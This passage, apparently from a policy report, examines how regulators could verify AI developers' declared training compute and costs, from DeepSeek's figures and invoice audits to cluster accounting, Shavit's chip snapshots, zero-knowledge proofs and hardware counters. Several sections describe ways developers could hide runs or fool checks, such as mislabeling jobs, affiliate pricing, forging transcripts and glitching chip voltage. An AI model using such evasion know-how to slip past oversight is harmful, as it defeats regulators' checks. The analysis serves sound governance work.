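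The first explanation is enough to account for the lower end of the range. With Cottier and colleagues' factor for experiments, V3's computing would cost $6.7 million to $22 million. If staff made up 29% to 49% of the total, the whole project would cost roughly $9 million to $44 million. This estimate is rough because the staff shares come from other companies' models and are based on depreciation instead of rental prices. A figure of several hundred million dollars probably includes the price of hardware that DeepSeek also used for other work.

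No outsider has publicly confirmed how many chip-hours V3 or R1 took, how much computing went into earlier experiments, or what DeepSeek paid for its chips. According to The Decoder, Nvidia confirmed that the H800s arrived before US export restrictions took effect, but a delivery date does not show how long DeepSeek used them. The R1 paper went through peer review at *Nature*, but scientific reviewers do not normally inspect a company's bills.

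CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that investors sold technology shares in January 2025 after DeepSeek released what it described as lower-cost systems. They did not wait for confirmation. A lot can therefore depend on a cost claim even when the training run is far below every legal threshold.

### Whether distillation hid most of V3's cost

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 as an example of misleading accounting. It argues that the true cost was much greater than $6 million because V3's development relied heavily on distillation from R1, and the published figure excluded R1's training.

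DeepSeek's report confirms the distillation but describes it as part of post-training. DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to help generate examples of reasoning in mathematics, coding and logic, then trained V3 on selected examples. In a test on an earlier model, V2.5, the technique raised the score on a mathematics benchmark from 74.6% to 83.2%. But pre-training and training on longer texts, which came before any distillation, account for 99.8% of V3's declared chip-hours.

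Casper and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had not reported R1's cost, but DeepSeek has since reported it. If the internal teacher model cost as much as the published R1, including it would raise V3's total by about 5%, to $5.87 million. Adding the cost of R1's base model as well would count it twice, because R1 and V3 share a base model and V3's total already includes it.

The internal teacher may have differed from the released R1, and DeepSeek also trained specialist models to produce some of the examples. The V3 cost table doesn't list the teacher or the specialist models separately. Casper and colleagues are right that this omission matters, but the available figures don't support their claim that distillation made V3 much more expensive than declared. The excluded research and trial runs are more likely to explain any large gap between the declared and actual cost.

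### Tracing the money

To check a declared cost, an auditor can follow it from the original agreement to the developer's accounts:

1. Read the contracts with cloud companies and data suppliers, looking for discounts, free credits, minimum payments and side agreements.
2. Get invoices directly from the suppliers and match them with bank payments.
3. Compare the chip-hours on the invoices with the cloud company's usage records, and find out which hours belong to the declared model.
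4. Search the general ledger, the company's full record of transactions, for related payments booked to other projects or affiliates.
5. Recalculate the cost at market prices if the supplier is an owner or affiliate of the developer.

Suppose a developer declares a final run of 30 million chip-hours at $2 each, or $60 million. The cloud company's invoices show $90 million for 45 million chip-hours. The developer says the other 15 million hours went to a different model, so the auditor asks for both projects' usage records. The auditor then finds in the ledger that a subsidiary paid a second cloud company $24 million in the same months. None of this proves the declaration is false, but the developer now has to explain $54 million of computing that it left out.

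If the developer owns its chips, the auditor needs the purchase invoices, asset register, depreciation schedule and electricity bills. The auditor still needs usage records to divide the cost between projects. These records matter more than in the rental case because they come from the developer and no outside invoice limits the total.

An accurate invoice can still be misleading if it comes from an affiliate, because the affiliate may not charge the market price. A cloud company that owns 30% of a developer might charge it $1 per chip-hour when other customers pay $2. A training run of 60 million chip-hours would then be invoiced at $60 million but cost $120 million at market prices. An affiliate could also charge more than the market price, which would help a developer that wanted to look bigger to investors.

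Tax authorities face a similar problem when related companies trade, and they generally ask what unrelated companies would have paid. An auditor can do the same, but market prices for chips are imprecise. At $1.60 an hour, the recent median in Sarı's index, the run above would cost $96 million instead of $120 million. Cottier and colleagues warn that public cloud prices are less reliable for individual models when the developer owns its hardware or has a special partnership with the provider. The best comparison is the price the same provider charges unrelated customers for a similar number of chips over a similar period.

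### Turning dollars back into chip-hours

An auditor can also use a cost to test a compute declaration:

chip-hours ≈ computing cost ÷ price per chip-hour.

Suppose a developer declares a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s and its accounts show a rental cost of $30 million. If an auditor knows only that H100s rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour, the money would buy 10 to 20 million chip-hours. At utilisation of 20% to 60%, those hours would produce between 7.1 × 10^24 and 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The declaration falls within that range, so the cost gives no reason to reject it.

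If the contract sets the price at $2 per chip-hour, the developer bought 15 million chip-hours, and the range narrows to between 1.1 × 10^25 and 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The declaration is below that range and also below the EU threshold. Idle time or other work on the same bill might explain the difference, but the auditor has a good reason to ask the developer about it.

The method is better at exposing exaggerated compute. If a developer declared 10^26 FLOP and a cost of $5 million, at $2 per H100-hour, each H100 would have had to run at 11 times its 16-bit peak rate. A cost too high for the declared compute may have an innocent explanation, but a cost far too low means that the developer got its chips some other way or that one of the figures is wrong.

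The cost has to come from actual payments. Dividing DeepSeek's $5.576 million by $2 per chip-hour gives exactly 2.788 million chip-hours, but only because DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying those hours by $2.

### Cost thresholds in earlier bills

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill valued the computing at average cloud prices at the start of training, so a discount from an affiliate would not have lowered the cost counted toward the threshold.

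The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from these if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. The final Act dropped both cost tests and uses revenue to determine which companies face its heaviest duties.

Small differences in the hourly price of chips could have decided whether the $5 million test applied. A run with V3's chip-hours costs $5.6 million at DeepSeek's assumed $2 an hour, but $3.2 million at $1.16.

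Because SB 1047 required a model to meet both tests, the cost threshold could also exempt models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP before reaching $100 million. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, that limit rises to 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP after 2.1 years and 5.7 × 10^26 after 4.2 years. SB 1047 would have adjusted the $100 million for general inflation, which would normally have raised the cost threshold even as computing became cheaper.

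Prices can also rise. A 40% increase in chip rents, like the one SemiAnalysis reported for the H100, would raise the cost of a $75 million training run to $105 million for the same amount of compute.

The definition of cost matters as much as the price. Cottier and colleagues find that the cost of training the largest models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2023. On that trend, if a definition halves the declared cost, the largest models cross any fixed dollar threshold nine or ten months later.

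### Should cost be a separate trigger?

Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, and crossing either one would trigger duties. Developers can pay people to write training data, which is expensive but takes no compute, or generate it with a model, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute. With both thresholds in place, a developer is less likely to keep a project out of scope by switching from one method to the other.

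They also see each threshold as a safeguard against errors or fraud in the other. A developer that pays to use another company's model as a teacher may not know how much compute that took, but it will have an invoice showing the cost.

Regulators have no agreed standard for calculating cost. Casper and colleagues knew of only one public set of guidelines for cost and compute accounting, from the Frontier Model Forum, and they leave the detailed rules for a new standard to future work. Those rules will be difficult to write. For example, their own definition of development excludes human labour, but human-written data is one of their main examples of a cost that should count. A developer might therefore avoid the cost threshold by employing writers directly instead of buying the same text from a supplier.

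Under their principles, developers would count everything they spend on a project's computing and data, including abandoned branches, and provide an itemised report. DeepSeek's declared cost for R1 would have to include V3's base model, which would raise it from $294,000 to at least $5.86 million, not counting the A100 experiments.

A separate cost trigger would also give regulators more to verify. If honest cost estimates can differ by a factor of 2, checks for a $100 million threshold would have to start at $50 million. These would be in addition to the checks within the guard band for compute, and some would cover projects whose compute is far below the legal limit.

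Compute is the better main trigger for duties meant to depend on a model's scale, because changes in rent, ownership and accounting don't affect it. A cost trigger is most useful for projects that buy much of their data or access to other models. Legislators who include one could have the regulator publish a quarterly reference price for each type of chip, and require developers to use the price in effect when training began. The developer would multiply its chip-hours by that price and add its payments for data and outside models, listing each payment separately so an auditor could match it with an invoice.

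## Checking declarations against records of all computing used

A developer can make its own figures agree with one another, but it has much less control over records that other companies keep. If it rents its chips, the cloud provider has records of how many it had and for how long, which a checker can use to test a declared run. The checker can also find undeclared runs by asking what the developer's other chips were used for at the time, because those runs still occupy chips and use electricity.

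### What cloud providers can see

The detail in a provider's records depends on its equipment and contracts, but most of the records that matter for a compute check cover billing, hardware or the network.

| Records | Typical contents | What a checker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Account holder, type and number of chips, hours, price | Who paid, and the most computing the chips could have done |
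| Hardware | Power draw, temperature, memory use, faults, sometimes a count of operations | How hard the chips worked and when they stood idle |
| Network | Amount and timing of traffic between chips and with the outside | Which chips worked together on one job |

Training leaves a recognisable pattern in these records. Each chip in a large run processes part of the data, exchanges results with the others, and starts the next step at the same time as they do. Traffic between the chips therefore rises and falls in unison every few seconds, often for weeks. Chips used to answer customers' questions usually work in smaller groups and are busiest when the customers are awake.

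Billing records alone give a rough range of the compute used, because they don't show the chips' utilisation. A count of operations from the hardware could narrow the range. But a customer that rents whole machines often runs its own software on them, and the provider may then see little more than power and network traffic.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that people can verify today or in the near future. The law does not yet provide for this. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers should have legal obligations connected with the AI their customers develop and deploy. Without such obligations, a checker has to ask the developer to authorise its provider to release the records. The provider should then send them straight to the checker so that the developer cannot edit them.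 If the developer refuses, that would be a good reason to choose it for a full audit, though not proof of a false declaration.

### What 95% accuracy leaves open

Software can search these records for signs of training. Ansari reports 95% accuracy, but on work that nobody had tried to disguise. A developer could disguise its training by mixing in other jobs or changing the timing of its traffic. Either would probably slow the training, and the 95% figure doesn't show how much disguise it would take to fool the software.

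Even for honest work, the accuracy of software that identifies training depends on the mix of jobs. If 95 of every 100 jobs on a cloud are not training, software that never reports training is right 95% of the time. Accuracy is also usually measured by the number of jobs, whereas a compute check has to count chip-hours. Suppose a provider runs 999 jobs of 1,000 chip-hours each and one job of 8 million chip-hours. Software that misses only the largest job is 99.9% accurate but misses 89% of the computing. At 35% utilisation on H100s, that job would use about 10^25 FLOP.

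Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the model generates the answers it will learn from, and chips doing this work behave much like chips serving customers. Generation can take more than half of the operations, so a checker who counted only the jobs labelled as learning could miss most of the compute the developer has to declare.

Classification therefore helps the checker find jobs that need an explanation. They still need the developer's own records to connect a job with a particular model.

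### When the provider and the developer are one company

Some of the largest developers own their data centres, so their billing records show transfers between departments, and their own staff maintain the hardware and network logs. A checker can still get outside evidence from the chip manufacturer's delivery records, the electricity company's meter readings, and any landlord or lender with a stake in the building. This evidence can confirm how many chips there are and roughly how heavily they were used, but not what they were used for.

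Electricity records are useful mainly for testing a claim that chips were idle. By the earlier estimate of 1.38 kilowatts per H100, a site with 100,000 of them draws about 138 megawatts when all are working, which comes to 298 gigawatt-hours over 90 days. A meter reading close to that total would contradict a developer's claim that 30% of its chips were switched off.

A provider can also compete with the developer. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that the companies of Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, bitter rivals, worked together to secure computing power. A rival has no obvious reason to help its customer hide a training run, so its records may be better evidence than a friendly provider's. But the customer will worry about what a rival can learn from detailed logs, and may insist on a contract limiting what the rival collects.

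### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published two related proposals for developers to account for all the computing they use. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that third-party auditors verify the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a procedure.

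All three propose that companies slow AI development by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable. Outsiders would need to be able to trust a company's claim that it had done so. Checking a single training compute figure is a narrower task, but it would require many of the same records.

According to Lifland, an auditor has to confirm both that the computing it can see follows the allocation the company claims and that the company has no other computing. An auditor who checks only the first could account accurately for the chips it sees and still undercount the company's total.

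The procedure from Dean and Larsen has four steps:

1. **Logging.** The company records every job with its chip-hours, chip type and dates. A research job also gets an owner, its code and datasets, and links to any jobs it started. A job for a customer gets the customer's account, the model, the number of tokens, and a note of whether the output feeds back into training.
2. **Classification.** The company converts different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. The company also estimates how much compute was idle.
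3. **Publication.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the shares, its methods and conversion ratios, an estimated error rate, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects from outside capabilities research.
4. **Audit.** A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research takes 64% of the compute, serving customers 19%, idle chips 7%, and safeguards and other research 4% each. These shares add up to 98%. The other 2% seems to be customer work that later feeds back into training, although they describe that work as part of the 19%.

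The random sample could be quite effective at exposing a single large false label. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s labelled a 10^25 FLOP training run as safety research. At 35% utilisation, the run would use 3.7% of the company's chip-hours over 90 days and nearly fill the 4% category for other research. Since a project's chance of selection depends on its compute, the company would almost certainly have to describe the run in public. The company could hide the run better by splitting it across many project names, so an auditor should trace the links between jobs instead of reading each description separately.

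The proposal's log omits a detail needed to check compute declarations. The company has to name the model for customer work, internal use and monitoring, but not for research jobs, which include training. A disclosure could therefore show correctly that capabilities research took 64% of the compute without showing whether that was one enormous run or 50 small ones. Adding a field for the model each job contributed to would solve most of this problem. Experiments that informed several models could have their own label, since the counting rules generally exclude them.

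Some customers' contracts also forbid the company from keeping transcripts. An auditor can see how many tokens passed through such an account but not what the model was doing, so the auditor should at least confirm that the account belongs to a real customer.

### Where the 6% comes from

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is their estimate for a proposed system, not the result of a trial audit. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are "not very confident in any given detail". Lifland rates his confidence in his own arguments as "medium".

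Two of Dean and Larsen's biggest worries are computing done outside the company's own systems and capabilities work that is mislabeled. Both can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A research team that wants to avoid a limit has an incentive to see its project as safety work, or to buy answers from another company's model instead of using its own chips. Dean and Larsen want each company's reports to state explicitly that the company has done neither.

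They also want penalties for false reports. They would start by making the disclosure part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to financial disclosures or regulation with stronger penalties. An executive who has to sign the figures may order a thorough internal check first, which could find mistakes that an outside auditor would miss.

Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on what the disclosure is for. Larsen and Dean discuss a cap of 15% on the share of compute used for capabilities work. If the error is six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%. That is well above the cap, but still easy to distinguish from the 64% in the example. The error matters more for training thresholds, because 6% of a large company's compute is a great many FLOP.

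### A compute account for one cluster

Compute accounting means comparing all the computing a cluster could have done with all the uses declared for it. Take a hypothetical developer with 100,000 H100s and a period of 90 days. The cluster has 216 million chip-hours. If the chips average 35% utilisation, they can perform

(216 × 10^6 hours) × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10^12) × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

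The developer's log accounts for 203 million of the 216 million chip-hours.

| Declared use | Chip-hours (millions) | Evidence from outside the research team |
|---|---|---|
| One training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 64 | Network traffic, saved copies of the model |
| Experiments and abandoned runs | 40 | Job records, interviews |
| Serving customers | 65 | Customers' bills, number of tokens |
| Internal use and data generation | 18 | Account records, stored output |
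| Idle, under repair or not yet in use | 16 | Power readings, repair records |
| Unexplained | 13 | None |
| Total | 216 | Purchase and delivery records |

The unexplained 13 million chip-hours are 6% of the total. At the cluster's average utilisation, they could have produced 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a secret run above the EU threshold of 10^25 but not for one above the American states' threshold of 10^26. A secret run could be more efficient than the average job. At 60% utilisation, the same hours would produce 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and 8-bit arithmetic could double that to 5.6 × 10^25, which is still well below 10^26.

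The other rows need checking too. If the developer can't support its claim about idle chips, the unexplained hours rise to 29 million, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Dean and Larsen count spare machines, downtime and newly delivered racks as idle. Each of these has an innocent explanation and should show up as low power draw.

Serving customers is probably the hardest row to check. Suppose the developer's model has 100 billion active parameters and the chips achieve 10% utilisation when generating text. At two operations per parameter per token, 65 million chip-hours would produce about 116 trillion tokens, and the auditor finds that many on customers' bills. But if the chips really achieved 12%, they needed only 54 million hours. The difference of 11 million hours could hide another 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the rest of the developer's account of its customer business was true. An auditor should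 therefore measure the serving speed on a few of the developer's machines instead of accepting the average it declares.

An auditor can also check where and when the unexplained hours occurred. Thirteen million chip-hours over 90 days is equivalent to about 6,000 chips running continuously. If 6,000 neighbouring chips have no declared use for the whole period, the auditor has reason to ask the developer what they were doing. But training a large model would have been difficult if the missing time consists of ten-minute gaps between jobs across all 100,000 chips. An account that shows where and when the gaps occurred can therefore be more useful than its total error suggests.

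The same applies to disclosures every two weeks. In two weeks, 6% of this cluster's computing is only about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which looks harmless, but over six or seven reports it adds up to the 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the example. The auditor should carry unexplained hours forward from one report to the next, because a hidden run leaves a shortfall every time, whereas honest mistakes should make the account too high in some reports and too low in others.

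### How precise an account has to be

The precision of a compute account limits which thresholds a regulator can enforce with it. If the threshold is T and the cluster can perform C in the period, the unexplained share of that computing must be smaller than T ÷ C. The table gives the largest share that would still rule out a hidden run at each size, assuming 90 days at 35% utilisation.

| Size of the developer's fleet | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
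|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 19% | 37% | The fleet is too small |
| 100,000 H100s | 1.9% | 3.7% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 H100s | 0.19% | 0.37% | 3.7% |

With an error of 6%, an auditor could enforce the 10^25 threshold at a company with 10,000 chips but not at one with 100,000. At a company with a million chips, the same error would be 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to hide a run above even the states' threshold. Fleets this large are now plausible. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the rented clusters Chinese companies can use to train their most advanced models are equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s.

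The same percentage error can hide more computing as companies buy more chips, while legal thresholds stay where they are. This matters most under rules that forbid or license individual runs. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for new models, the auditor of a 100,000-chip fleet would have to account for all but 0.37% of its computing. The error matters least for developers that have already accepted the heavier duties for other models, since one more undeclared run may not change their legal position much.

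One remedy is to keep separate accounts for each cluster. If a company with a million chips has ten sites of 100,000, with no fast connection between them, an auditor can treat each site as its own fleet and look for a training run there. Accounts accurate to within 6% would then be enough for the 10^26 threshold again. This works only while developers train each model at a single site.

Auditors will probably need measuring equipment that the developer does not control to get the error below a few per cent. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, and one scheme it describes relies on hardware built for verification.

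### Finding computing outside the account

All of this assumes the auditor knows about every chip. If the developer in the example rented another 10,000 H100s through a subsidiary and left them out, its account for the first 100,000 could still balance. A developer can also divide work among several providers, so one provider's records may show only part of it.

Identifying customers is the most direct way to find such chips. A provider that knows its customers and their owners can tell a regulator which developer is behind an unfamiliar company name. Banks already do this under "know your customer" rules. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule with a similar effect for rented chips on 16 November 2026. According to ChinaTalk, exporters need a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent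 of about 760 H100s. The rule counts companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese and intermediaries that knowingly serve them. If a data centre does not answer questions about its customers, the Bureau treats it as a potential violator.

The rule is meant to restrict China's access to chips, not to check compute declarations, but its size limit would also suit a regulator. At 35% utilisation, 760 H100s need about 440 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, so customers renting fewer are unlikely to cross it unnoticed on a single cluster. The limit would be much too high for a treaty threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which 760 H100s could reach in about 44 days.

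The rule's treatment of silence is worth copying. If a penalty applies only to providers who know the answer, a provider that suspects its customer has a reason not to ask. But the rule has a large gap. ChinaTalk notes that it does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects the Bureau to clarify this, but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

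Another approach is a register of large clusters, in which each operator would list its sites, the chips installed at each one, and the chips' owner and main users. A regulator could compare the entries with chip manufacturers' sales and ask about any missing chips. The minimum cluster size for the register depends on the verification threshold. To catch a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP that lasts up to six months, the register would have to include clusters of about 930 H100s or more. The reporting threshold for clusters in President Biden's executive order was far higher, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster of 37,000 H100s could have performed 10^26 FLOP in 90 days without meeting that threshold.

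Small sites are easy to overlook. Hindustan Times reports that San Francisco Compute, a company that inspects data centres and rents out their chips, found AI servers in what looked like a converted chicken coop in rural America. Such brokers have a commercial reason to look where officials don't, so a regulator might learn a lot by asking them. The register should also list only chips that are already running. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told the newspaper that companies had cancelled many announced projects or built far less than they said they would.

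Without a register, outsiders can only estimate how much computing they cannot see, and their estimates can change a lot. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that remote access supplied more than a third of China's AI compute. By November, using a new model of Chinese compute, it had lowered that estimate to about a fifth. Finished AI models sometimes provide better evidence. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese companies carry the fingerprint of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which those companies could have obtained only by renting or smuggling. Such a fingerprint can reveal an undeclared source of computing, but not how many chips a developer used or for how long.

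Employees can explain the purpose of a job, which records don't show. An engineer may know that a project labelled as safety research is training the next model, or a member of the finance team may have paid for a cluster that never appeared in the log. Dean and Larsen warn of conspiracies inside a company that are hidden from its leaders, and a whistleblower may be the only source of information about them.

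Existing whistleblower protections are patchy for staff who might report undeclared training runs. California's SB 53 mainly protects employees who report violations if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A cluster engineer or an accountant is more likely to notice a missing run but may not qualify. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, sees signs that whistleblower protections for AI staff could win supermajorities in the new US Congress. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

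A regulator can't control when whistleblowers come forward, and a lack of reports is little evidence that declarations are accurate. Some whistleblowers will be mistaken or angry with their employer, so a reporting channel should ask for details that others can check, such as the site, the dates and the approximate number of chips. An auditor can then request the power and network records for that cluster and compare them with its entry in the compute account, without revealing who made the report.

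## Technical proof when the parties do not trust each other

Most of the checks described so far rely on honest records kept by someone outside the developer, such as a cloud company or an electricity supplier. Rival states may not be able to rely on each other's records, because a government could order its developers, cloud companies and utilities to give the same false account. It might also refuse to show inspectors the model or its training data. Inspectors would then need evidence that is hard to forge even for someone who controls all the records, and that they can check without seeing the model or the data.

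No method can yet provide technical proof about a large training run when the parties do not trust each other. The designs below mostly assume that a cheat wants to keep looking honest, so they need only make cheating likely to be discovered, not impossible.

### Commitments

A cryptographic commitment fixes a record without revealing it. Suppose a developer writes "this run will use 15 trillion tokens" and adds a long random number. The developer puts both through a hash function, a public calculation that turns any data into a short string called a hash, and gives the hash to an inspector. The inspector can't work backwards from the hash to the sentence, and the random number prevents them from finding it by trying every plausible token count. When the developer later reveals the sentence and the random number, the inspector repeats the calculation. If the developer has changed 15 trillion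 to 12 trillion, the hashes won't match.

A developer can also commit to a whole dataset by hashing each item, hashing the results in pairs, and repeating this until a single hash remains. It can then reveal one item, along with the few intermediate hashes that connect it to the final hash, and keep the other items secret.

A commitment proves only that a record hasn't changed since the developer committed to it. The developer can commit to a false record, so inspectors also need something that ties the record to the computation the chips actually ran.

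### Snapshots, transcripts and partial reruns

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes to make that connection through the model's parameters, also called weights, which change throughout training. The scheme has five steps:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory onwards and keep a directory of who owns each one.
2. At random times, perhaps once every ten days, built-in software pauses each chip and copies the part of the model in its memory. It stores a hash of this snapshot where the developer can't alter it, and the developer keeps the snapshot itself.
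3. The developer keeps a training transcript for every run, with the settings, the data in the order of use, and copies of the whole model saved along the way. It gives the inspector only hashes of these.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, examine them for tampering, and ask the developer which transcript explains each stored hash.
5. The developer loads parts of that transcript onto a computer that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The computer checks them against the hashes, repeats the training between two saved copies of the model, and reports only whether the result matches.

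Training compute can be calculated from an accepted transcript, because the transcript records the model's size and the number of training tokens. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 100 billion parameters, which corresponds to 15 trillion tokens. If an inspected chip holds a snapshot taken after 18 trillion tokens, that snapshot should not match anything in the declared transcript.

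Small understatements are harder to catch. If the true total was 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, only snapshots from the last quarter of the run contradict the false declaration. Similarly, Shavit guarantees detection only of runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from before the limit is consistent with a run that stopped in time.

Inspectors need to examine only a small share of the chips. For a developer with 100,000 H100s, inspecting about 770 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of roughly 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end. For a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates 232,000 chip inspections a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

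The reruns are the weak part because repeating the same training usually gives slightly different parameters. The inspector therefore can't require an exact match, which makes forgery easier. Researchers have already fooled an earlier version of the test, which was designed to prove who had trained a model. Forgery is harder to prevent in Shavit's version because the developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on forging another than the original training cost.

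Inspectors have some partial defences. They can require every run to start from random parameters generated in a known way, so that a developer can't report one long run as several short ones. They can also keep some of their tests secret. The developer can commit to its data and settings before training, when it doesn't know what the snapshots will contain. This commitment is difficult to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own data during training.

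The scheme also provides no information about chips it does not cover. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and Shavit had no reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove to an inspector that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. For example, it could show that the number behind a commitment is below 10^25 while keeping the number secret. Applied to training, it would remove the need for a computer that both sides trust.

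*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes an architecture and estimates that it would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training. The paper cites an earlier estimate of a 500,000-fold increase. The saving comes mainly from proving small random samples instead of the whole calculation.

Before training, the developer commits to the model's design, its starting parameters, its data and a maximum FLOP total. During training, the developer's chips commit to intermediate results at every step, while the auditor's device hashes the traffic between servers. The auditor then picks a step and some of the numbers calculated in it. The developer reruns that step on its own chips and produces a proof that those numbers follow from the committed design, data and parameters. If the auditor picks 4,605 numbers at random from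 one set of results, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of that set is about 1 in 10^20.

Each proof of a step also includes a running FLOP total and shows that this total is still below the declared maximum. But a full proof of one step for a model like Llama 3.1 405B would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips, so the auditor could ask for only a few proofs. The auditor relies on the device that monitors the network to know how many steps there were.

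A developer that wanted to understate its compute would have to declare a smaller model, less data or fewer steps than it used. A larger model wouldn't fit the committed parameters, extra data would be missing from the committed dataset, and extra steps would show up in the network traffic. If the developer trained on twice the declared data, half the steps would use undeclared data, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding one. If it used only 10% more data than declared, the auditor would need 49 checks for the same chance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proofs for a compute total alone would cost $15,000 to $25,000 once the system is in place.

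The auditor never sees the parameters, the data or the detailed design, but could infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

The estimate of 2% to 10% overhead rests on limited evidence. Most of the overhead comes from making training exactly repeatable, since chips normally add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% on eight H100s with a 7-billion-parameter model, then applied that figure to a 405-billion-parameter model. Their figure leaves out the extra slowdown when developers split each layer between chips in the same server. The repeatable methods now available for splitting layers this way reduce the communication speed between those chips by 64% to 89%.

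The architecture covers only the pre-training of dense models, so it would apply to Llama 3.1 405B but not to DeepSeek-V3, which is a mixture of experts. It also excludes reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centres, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they could add both without a redesign. The proof cannot rule out a second run on chips that the auditor's device doesn't monitor, so that check is left to compute accounting.

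Nobody has yet produced such a proof for the backward pass of a language model with even a million parameters in the number formats that chips use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest of their 13 open problems and accept that they would have to redesign the protocol if they could not solve it. They hope to have a deployable proof of concept in about three years.

### Chips that count operations and sign receipts

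A chip could also count its own operations and issue a signed receipt for each job. It would sign with a secret key that only it holds, so anyone could check that the receipt came from that chip. The receipt might give the number of operations and hashes of the job's input and output.

In *Part II* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a design called flexHEG that could support technical proof between parties that do not trust each other. A separate guarantee processor, whose design is published, monitors the AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure shows whether anyone has tampered with the processor or the chip, and in the stricter version it disables the AI chip if anyone tries.

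Ansari reports that flexHEG would prevent double counting, which is a problem because developers reuse models. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two versions with another 10^24 FLOP each, and merges them. If each version's receipt includes the base model's compute, the two receipts add up to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, although the developer used only 8 × 10^24.

One solution is for each receipt to have a unique number, cover only new operations, and list the receipts for everything the job used as input. An inspector can then follow the links back from the finished model and count each receipt once. All the receipts from a chip should also add up to the total on its counter, so that the inspector can tell if the developer left any out.

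Even an accurate counter may not give the figure the law requires, because it includes operations repeated to save memory, which the European Commission doesn't count. The inspector would still need the developer's records to subtract those operations.

Ansari compares three kinds of counter. The H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but they are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest protection against cheating. Thousands of tiny security circuits could split the counting and would take up less than 1% of the chip's area, but no single barrier would protect them all. A guarantee processor in an enclosure is easier to protect, but all data entering and leaving the chip would have to pass through it, and nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip. He suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules and the enclosure for treaties.

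A determined state could probably defeat the protection on a single chip. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack that briefly disturbs a chip's voltage just as it checks its built-in software, so that the chip accepts an altered version. Physically tampering with thousands of chips without leaving traces would be much harder, so Ansari thinks visible signs of tampering, combined with inspections, may be enough. He worries more about a secret weakness added at the factory, since every chip in the production run would have it.

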